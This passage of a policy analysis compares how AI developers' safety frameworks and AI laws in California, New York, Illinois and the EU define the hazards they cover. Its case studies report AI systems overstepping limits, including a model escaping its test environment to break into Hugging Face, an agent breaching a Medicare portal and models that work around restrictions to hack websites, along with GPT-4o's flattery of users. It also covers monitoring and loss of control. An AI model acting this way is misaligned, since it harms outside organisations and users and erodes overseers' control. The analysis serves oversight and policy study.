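Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also works backwards from harm, but it lists capabilities. The company identifies how a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk domain, then determines the minimum ability the model would need to contribute to that harm, which it calls a critical capability level. DeepMind runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches such a level, so that it has time to prepare security measures and deployment safeguards. In the September 2025 version, the domains included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In April 2026, DeepMind added tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones.

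A critical capability level is easier to test for than an outcome, but it depends heavily on the path to harm that DeepMind had in mind. If an attacker finds a path that needs less skill or a different skill, a model may be dangerous before it reaches the level.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds. One covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new and potentially far worse kinds. A third covers models that people rely on in high-stakes settings, where a misaligned model could do lasting damage. The last covers models that greatly accelerate research. Anthropic uses a "strong argument" standard of safety for these thresholds. Its February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on the criteria for selecting threat models, so Anthropic, like OpenAI and Meta, applies written criteria before adding a hazard to its list.

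The threshold for high-stakes settings depends on where people use the model and what they let it control, so it isn't a simple measure of ability. The same model could be harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous as the administrator of a company's servers. The danger of a reactive chemical also depends on where it is put, as the driver's delivery to the wrong tank at Whitehall Leather showed.

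### The case for a short list

OpenAI keeps its list short because it believes that only "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It sets a high bar for inclusion so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. There are also practical arguments for concentrating on a few capabilities, even if more are dangerous.

One reason to keep a list of hazards short is that each hazard takes a lot of work to assess. To track a category properly, OpenAI needs a threat model, automated tests that it can run before every model release, and slower investigations, which in biology can include laboratory studies, to check that the automated tests measure what they appear to measure. Specialists had to write its current biology tests, which cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. A company that spread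 the same effort over 30 hazards would probably learn little about any of them.

A second argument is that binding thresholds need accurate tests. Suppose each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and the errors are independent. With three categories, a safe model has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 categories, the chance is about 64%. If every alarm can delay a release or pause development, a long list of poor tests could repeatedly hold up safe models, and a company might start to ignore the alarms. This is the over-inclusiveness problem from the first section, and it justifies the measurability criterion better than convenience does.

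The third argument is that safeguards against listed hazards also protect against others. Strong security stops a thief from stealing a model, whatever the thief wants it for. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability included isolated test environments and restrictions on network access, which would also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Similarly, OpenAI says it tracks cybersecurity partly because a model able to break out of its restrictions could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

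This protection is uneven. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does not stop it from committing fraud. Under these frameworks, a listed capability usually triggers even the general safeguards, so a model that was unremarkable at biology, hacking and research but dangerous in some other way might never trigger them. Such a model may be unlikely, because general improvements tend to raise many abilities together, but specialised models could be an exception.

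The arguments about depth and false alarms are convincing reasons to keep the list of binding thresholds short, but weaker reasons to look for only a few hazards. A developer could screen for many dangers with quick tests and reserve its intensive tests for those that look serious. OpenAI's research categories and Meta's workshops already partly do this.

The four frameworks use the following tests to set their scope:

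| Framework | How a hazard gets in | Type of scope once it is in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outcome-based test, narrowed by three further criteria including measurability | List of three categories, with capability thresholds in each |
| Meta | Outcome-based test, limited to scenarios that Meta can simulate | List of eight outcomes and 12 scenarios, with measured cut-offs for some |
| Google DeepMind | Analysis of paths to severe harm | List of capability levels within named domains |
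| Anthropic | Written criteria for selecting threat models | List of four thresholds, at least one of which depends on how people use the model |

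## Whether AI lists have already missed hazards

AI developers have been publishing and revising their hazard lists since 2023, and some of the hazards they left out, removed or misjudged have since caused problems. Leaving a hazard off a list does little damage if the hazard turns out to be minor.

### What developers have added and removed

OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive". The table gives the main changes four developers have made to their lists. The dates come mostly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and the successive versions of OpenAI's framework.

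| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy, with a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with the four categories above |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework, with autonomy among its domains |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Downgrades autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing; adds a threshold for AI research |
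| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Drops autonomy; adds deceptive alignment (an AI system purposefully undermining human control) |
| February 2025 | Meta | First framework, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for helping state CBRN weapons programmes; splits AI research into two levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion; moves autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risks to research categories |
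| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; drops nuclear and radiological weapons |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds tracked capability levels below the critical ones |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Redefines its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons around replacing scarce experts |
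| By late 2026 | Meta | Second version adds loss of control |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook. In its log, Anthropic describes the February 2026 version only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate summary. A reader has to compare versions to see that thresholds once written for CBRN weapons now mention only chemical and biological ones. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI's list of its 2025 changes was incomplete.

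Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all downgraded autonomous replication within six months. Anthropic had chosen its original threshold partly as a placeholder while it studied the threat, and later decided that the abilities it covered did not require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind thought its new section on misalignment covered most of the danger. OpenAI thought the threat models were immature. OpenAI had already classified a model that could "survive and replicate in the wild" as a Critical risk in its 2023 framework, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* presented self-replication as a new category. By the end of April 2025, none of the three developers had a threshold that required stronger safeguards specifically for this ability.

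It is hard to measure how long a warning takes to reach a list, because nobody records when each hazard was first raised. OpenAI's 2023 framework at least shows when one major developer publicly treated certain hazards as potentially catastrophic. Counting from that December:

- **AI research:** Anthropic added a threshold after 10 months.
- **Manipulation:** Google DeepMind added it after 21 months.
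- **Cyberattacks:** Anthropic still had no threshold after 31 months, in its July 2026 version.

These are minimum delays, since researchers had discussed all three hazards before 2023.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model's persuasiveness on a four-level scale. A "medium" model could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

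By April 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level for persuasion. Reaching the next level could have blocked a release. OpenAI then removed the category and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected experts' reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models approached them. An anonymous safety researcher thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found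 that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

A laboratory test for a "country-wide change agent" is hard to imagine, which is a good reason not to attach a binding threshold to persuasion. But the difficulty of testing does not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether, because it kept autonomous replication as a research category even though that also lacks a good test. Monitoring after release is better suited to catching customers who misuse a model for propaganda than to detecting the model's own bad influence on its users.

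Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later, and the law has since required other developers to address manipulation again. The two companies had access to much the same public evidence, so the difference probably comes more from how they judged severity and measurement than from a new discovery.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

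None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision to restrict it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's findings on the four hazards the policy covers were consistent with this. It judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and thought the risk from new kinds would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It rated misalignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier models, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research.

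Adding a cyber threshold would not necessarily have changed this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In the February 2026 version, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. On April 2, five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development in any circumstances it thought appropriate. It could therefore hold the model back, but apparently the policy did not require it to.

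Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disagreed about the footnote. One reading was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have been distinguishing a specific danger from the more general ones the policy addresses.

The second reading fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's definition includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which a cyberattack could more easily cause. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own but still finds it odd to exclude them from the main threat models.

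Anthropic had already considered the hazard. From 2024 its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them, and the system card has a section of cyber tests. Cyber offence is therefore best classified as a hazard that fell below the framework's severity level. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since the announcement without adding a cyber threshold.

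This case is good evidence that a company can respond to a hazard outside its list, but listing the hazard would have let outsiders compare the response with a published commitment. They could do this for OpenAI, which had published a cyber threshold before its Astra model reached it. Anthropic's policy gave them no such standard for Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it later released the next model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, without those safeguards.

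### GPT-4o and vulnerable users

On April 25, 2025, ten days after removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May it said that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

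Researchers already knew that language models tended to repeat a user's views back to them. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had found this in 2022.

The most serious reports of harm concern GPT-4o more generally. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the April 25 update, so it cannot have contributed.

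It is unclear how many people such behaviour has harmed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm done by ChatGPT. But a harm that looks small in each conversation can still be large in total. If the model gravely harmed one in 200 of these people, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total would be 2,800, which would reach the "thousands of people" in OpenAI's current severity criterion.

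Even then, the hazard might fail OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. A death is irreversible, but the criterion seems meant for disasters that society cannot stop.

Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have helped. Its levels were based on how well a model could change people's beliefs compared with human writers, but a sycophantic model can do damage by agreeing with what someone already believes.

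OpenAI's framework did not list sycophancy as a hazard, and the company would probably have placed it below the severity level as well. OpenAI responded through its ordinary safety work, promising to treat behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a launch and, in October, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests.

### Agents that broke into real systems

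In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

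OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and began rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

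Another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases, and the company released reports on six of them. By mid-October it had published 19 reports, according to Fortune.

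Anthropic had similar problems. Mowshowitz notes that in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. In October it disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some involving websites run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

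Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing at least one break-in during n runs would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance would have required about 141,000 runs. A developer could therefore test for the right behaviour and still miss it.

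Both companies' lists partly covered the hazard. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity and had research categories for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. Anthropic had a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. But its risk assessment for Mythos Preview focused on a model tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it (Anthropic's example is altering the results of safety research), whereas the victims in 2026 included outside organisations. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's August risk report for focusing on intentional harm and excluding honest mistakes, when much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental.

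These incidents are best classified as cases where the companies had named the hazard but could not measure it adequately. OpenAI's list included the relevant skill, hacking, but the company had underestimated the model that used it.

### Whether smaller harms count as a failure

| Hazard | Position in the framework | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic tested for it but had no threshold | Below the severity level |
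| GPT-4o's sycophancy | OpenAI had no category for it | Unnamed, and probably below the severity level |
| Agents breaking into real systems | Both companies listed related hazards | Named but inadequately measured |

Developers can reasonably reply that a framework for catastrophes has not failed when it leaves out smaller harms. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the company's framework was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Similarly, a worker slipping on a wet floor would not be a failure of the PSM standard, which is meant to prevent catastrophic chemical releases.

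This reply works reasonably well for GPT-4o, if someone at the company is responsible for the smaller harms. It works less well for the agent incidents, because small accidents can have the same causes as large ones. The PSM standard requires companies to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if it did not. At Morton, supervisors treated overheated batches as a quality problem until a reactor exploded.

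A minor incident should be judged by whether the same failure could cause a disaster with a stronger model or wider access. At Hugging Face, a model escaped during testing because OpenAI underestimated it and did not monitor it closely enough. The same mistakes could have much worse results with a more capable model and a more sensitive target. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

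### How well the chemical comparison holds

The comparison is strongest on mixtures and process conditions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that frontier systems' capabilities depend on "context, prompting, tool integrations, and downstream system interactions". In the style of the earlier formula for reactivity, the danger of a model is not g(m) but something more like

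g(m, T, P, A, O),

where m is the model, T the tools it can use, P its permissions, A the other agents it works with and O the oversight it receives. A list of capabilities mainly describes m.

Anthropic's models were supposed to work in a closed environment, and the evaluation became dangerous when they got internet access the designers had not planned for, much as Napp's blender became dangerous when water got in. Permissions can also combine badly. In a hypothetical example, one agent can read a hospital's patient records and another can post on the hospital's public website. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they could if the first passes a file to the second. There is less evidence on interacting agents than on tools and permissions.

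Developers cannot test every combination of tools. If a company can switch each of 20 tools on or off, there are more than a million possible sets. Developers can test the most dangerous sets, however, and OpenAI's 2023 definitions already referred to a "tool-augmented model". When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level, it considered what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". The blender comparison is also imperfect because an agent may search for a way around its restrictions, while water does not search for a leak.

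AI lists are updated much faster than OSHA's, which has not changed in more than thirty years. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, a revision about every four months, though only three of the eight revisions added or removed a threshold. OpenAI took 16 months to publish a second version and was still using that version's three categories 19 months later. Faster revision also makes it easier to remove a hazard. OpenAI could drop persuasion by publishing a new document, whereas OSHA would need a rulemaking to take a chemical off its list.

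Hazards are easier to measure in chemistry than in AI. A joule of heat means the same thing in every laboratory, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic has tried to define one threshold by the pace of AI progress, asking whether a year now brings as much progress as two years would have brought before AI contributed much to the research. It revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". AI tests can also stop detecting improvements as models become more capable, whereas a calorimeter still works when chemists invent a more energetic compound. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests of research ability no longer registered improvements in its models.

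The CSB found that over 90% of its reactive incidents involved hazards already documented in the literature. All three hazards examined here had also been described in general terms before they caused concern, though one might expect AI hazards to be more surprising, and Pachocki said after the Hugging Face breach that "you should expect the unexpected". Cyberattacks were on OpenAI's list in 2023, researchers had measured sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's first framework mentioned models that might escape from their developer's control.

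Three well-known cases cannot show what share of AI hazards are documented in advance. The documentation in these cases was also less specific than what chemists had. Napp's managers knew that their own ingredients reacted with water, whereas OpenAI's staff could have read only that some future model might escape.

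## How AI laws define the risks they cover

OpenAI was free to drop persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the framework was voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to manage certain risks from their most advanced models, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Legislators had to decide, as OSHA and the EPA once did, how far to rely on a list to define those risks.

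### California's harm threshold and three routes

Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, a large developer's framework must deal with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

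- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm threshold on its own would be an outcome-based definition. California adds a list of routes, so in the notation of the first section its law covers x only if

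H(x, r) > S for some foreseeable r ∈ R,

where R contains the three routes above. The phrase that joins the two parts is "arising from a single incident involving", and it works as a logical "and": the harm must be large enough and the route must be on the list. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead presents the harm threshold and the three routes as four alternatives. On that reading, the law would cover any disaster that a frontier model might cause, and also an unsupervised model that stole $20. The statute's wording does not support it.

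The "and" leaves out every disaster that happens by another route. Some of these are not especially exotic:

- **Cyberattacks that a person directs.** If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network and supervises it throughout, the second route probably does not apply. This is a large omission, because a model that removes bottlenecks for human attackers already meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.
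- **Accidents.** Suppose a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, and the resulting gas release kills 100 people. Murder and assault generally require some kind of guilty intent, so an honest mistake would probably not count. The legislature's findings mention "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but the definition includes a malfunction only if it takes one of the three routes.
- **Conventional weapons.** Expert help with an ordinary bomb is not help with a chemical weapon in the usual sense, even if the bomb kills hundreds of people.
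- **Manipulation.** A person could use a model to incite a massacre without the model doing anything on the list.

The "single incident" condition also excludes harm that builds up over time. If a chatbot worsened thousands of users' mental illnesses over a year, the harm would not qualify because it would consist of many separate injuries. A fall in share prices does not count either, because the statute does not treat lost equity value as property damage.

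Three further exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this limit on sources stops a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The limit may be easy to get around, however, since somebody could post the chatbot's answer on a website.

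California's definition also affects what the state learns about new hazards. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a similar breach would qualify only if it caused harm on the catastrophic scale, or if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The PSM standard is better designed in this respect because it requires near misses to be investigated.

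From 2027, California's Department of Technology must each year recommend any necessary updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Nobody has a specific duty to review the three routes. Because they are in the statute itself, adding a fourth would take new legislation, whereas OSHA could have extended its list through rulemaking.

### New York and Illinois

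New York originally planned a different test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares SB 53 with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

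New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same three routes and exclusions. New York thus accepted a lower threshold of harm and a "foreseeable" risk instead of a probable one. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definition is also the same in every respect that matters here.

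The three laws differ more in their duties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
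| Official review of the law | Yearly, covering which models and developers it applies to | Yearly report from 2028, which may recommend any change | Yearly report from 2029, which may recommend any change |

New York and Illinois provide better for review because their officials could recommend adding a new route to the definition. New York's new AI office can also make rules to implement the law, including additional reporting requirements, but it probably could not change a definition enacted by the legislature. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers have complied with the law, so they would have no particular reason to point out gaps in its definition.

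Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the three states. A developer can therefore satisfy all three with one analysis of catastrophic risk, but all three also have the same coverage gap. OSHA inherited gaps in much the same way when it borrowed from NFPA 49.

### The EU's four risks and its search for others

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The accompanying Code of Practice explains how they can do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary and developers can show compliance in other ways. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, however.

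Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
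- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and use it.

This definition is outcome-based, but it sets no fixed threshold S, such as a number of deaths, and has no closed set of routes. The first condition partly overlaps with OpenAI's "net new" criterion because it excludes dangers that ordinary software already poses. This condition can be hard to apply. For example, a flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might harm public health on a large scale, but its developer could argue that much weaker models flatter people too.

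The Code's Safety and Security chapter combines this broad definition with a short list. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises its two approaches to identifying risks: a structured process and a set of specified risks. In practice a developer would proceed as follows:

1. **Compile candidates.** The developer lists risks that the model might pose, starting from the five kinds of harm in the AI Act. It considers outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or independent scientific panel.
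2. **Analyse them.** For each candidate, the developer considers the nature of the risk, such as how quickly it could spread and whether people could reverse the harm. It also considers the sources of the risk. These include the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its access to tools.
3. **Select the systemic risks.** The developer decides which candidates meet the legal definition.
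4. **Add the specified risks.** Whatever the earlier steps produced, the developer must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. **Write scenarios.** For each risk it has identified, the developer describes how the model could lead to the harm.

The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must do this whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one.

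The Code sets a minimum with a predefined list of risks, and the developer must also look for risks beyond that list. The Seveso Directive has a similar structure, but its categories depend on measurements that any laboratory can repeat, whereas the Code's open-ended part depends on the developer's imagination and honesty.

### If a developer finds nothing new

A developer could complete the first three steps, find no additional systemic risks and assess only the four specified risks. That would not in itself breach the Code, because there may be no other systemic risks, or none that anyone can reasonably foresee.

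The AI Office could still question how the developer searched for risks. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, which a single afternoon of brainstorming is unlikely to do.

Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the rules. The first step is technical discussions with the company, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, the Office can request information, ask for access to the model to run its own evaluations, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,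 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The Office does not have to notice every missing risk itself. The scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. This gives outside experts a way to raise a hazard that a developer has overlooked, which the three American laws lack. (Members of the public can report critical safety incidents under those laws, but only after something has happened.)

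Still, the AI Office or the panel has to suspect a particular danger before the Office can do much about it, and the company knows far more about its own model than either does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's powers look strong enough to correct a developer that ignores a known risk, but are less likely to reveal a risk that nobody has thought of.

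### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

These laws have already changed what companies publish. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI released a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations. According to OpenAI, the document serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires.

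OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The figures come from California's law, but OpenAI's definition omits the law's three routes to such harm. OpenAI then says the definition "currently addresses" four categories, the same four that the EU Code specifies.

Some of OpenAI's wording combines the two laws. Its "loss of control" category includes both the inability to direct or shut down a model and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Its "cyber offense" category covers help for malicious actors, so it includes the supervised attacks that California's second route seems to miss.

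The clearest effect of the EU's list was to add harmful manipulation to OpenAI's document, but the list did much less to change how OpenAI handles that risk. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its own framework 13 months earlier. Harmful manipulation is now one of the document's four categories, but OpenAI has not given it any levels of severity. For the other three, it describes three tiers of capability and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and still argues, much as it did in 2025, that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

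The laws also name nuclear and radiological weapons, as does OpenAI's category, but the category's two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, for much the same reasons that OpenAI gave in its Preparedness Framework. A hazard can therefore be on a legal list without having a threshold.

OpenAI's document has no fifth category, an early sign that the EU's open-ended search may not have led the company to recognise a new kind of systemic risk. This is weak evidence, because the document is only a summary and OpenAI may have reported other risks to the AI Office for individual models.

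GovAI notes that Anthropic has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its own policy, to meet its statutory duties. Having two documents lets a company experiment in the voluntary one. Under SB 53, a developer faces a penalty for departing from its legal framework, so it has a reason to include only what the law requires in that document.

### Anthropic's proposed legislation

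Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal in June, written mainly for the US federal government. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but most of the duties would concern four "enumerated" risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test for each, publish a risk report at least every six months, and engage an independent evaluator.

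Anthropic's proposed list includes offensive cyber operations, for which its own Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold, and leaves out chemical weapons, for which the policy has one. Anthropic chose risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. These criteria are reasonable, but the difference between the two lists suggests that the resulting list depends heavily on who applies them and for what purpose.

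Anthropic's proposal would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A government agency would have to review these criteria at least annually. California's required review also concerns which developers the law covers. Anthropic expects that the list of risks may also need to change and suggests that agency rulemaking could help keep guidance current, but it proposes no regular review of the list.

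It also calls for limits on the agency's discretion. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk, but only on specified violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or evaluator of significant catastrophic risk in one of the four categories. If an evaluator found a serious danger outside those categories, the agency could not stop the model under that option.

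### Four invented events

Four hypothetical events show where the definitions differ. The laws concern risks rather than past events, so the test is whether a developer that foresaw each event would have to treat it as a covered risk.

1. **Chemical weapon.** A model gives a terrorist expert help in making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people.
2. **Theft.** A user tells a model to make money and leaves it unsupervised. In a single operation, it breaks into a payment company and steals $2 billion.
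3. **Manipulation.** A political group uses a model to send personalised false rumours to millions of people. The riots that follow kill 200.
4. **Interaction.** One company's model manages batteries on a power grid, and another's schedules electricity use at factories. Both stay within their permissions, but each reacts to the other in a way that destabilises the grid and destroys $5 billion of equipment.

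| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapon, 60 deaths | Yes | Yes, as a specified risk | Yes | Catastrophic, but not one of the four risks that developers must test for |
| Theft, $2 billion | Yes | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes | Yes, as a cyber operation |
| Manipulation, 200 deaths | No | Yes, as a specified risk | Yes, but with no tiers | No |
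| Interaction, $5 billion | No | Only if the developer identifies it | Meets the definition of harm but fits no category | No |

Some answers could change with a different threshold or slightly different facts. New York's original threshold of 100 deaths would have excluded the chemical weapon. If the model had stolen the money from thousands of people over a year, a court might not treat the theft as a single incident.

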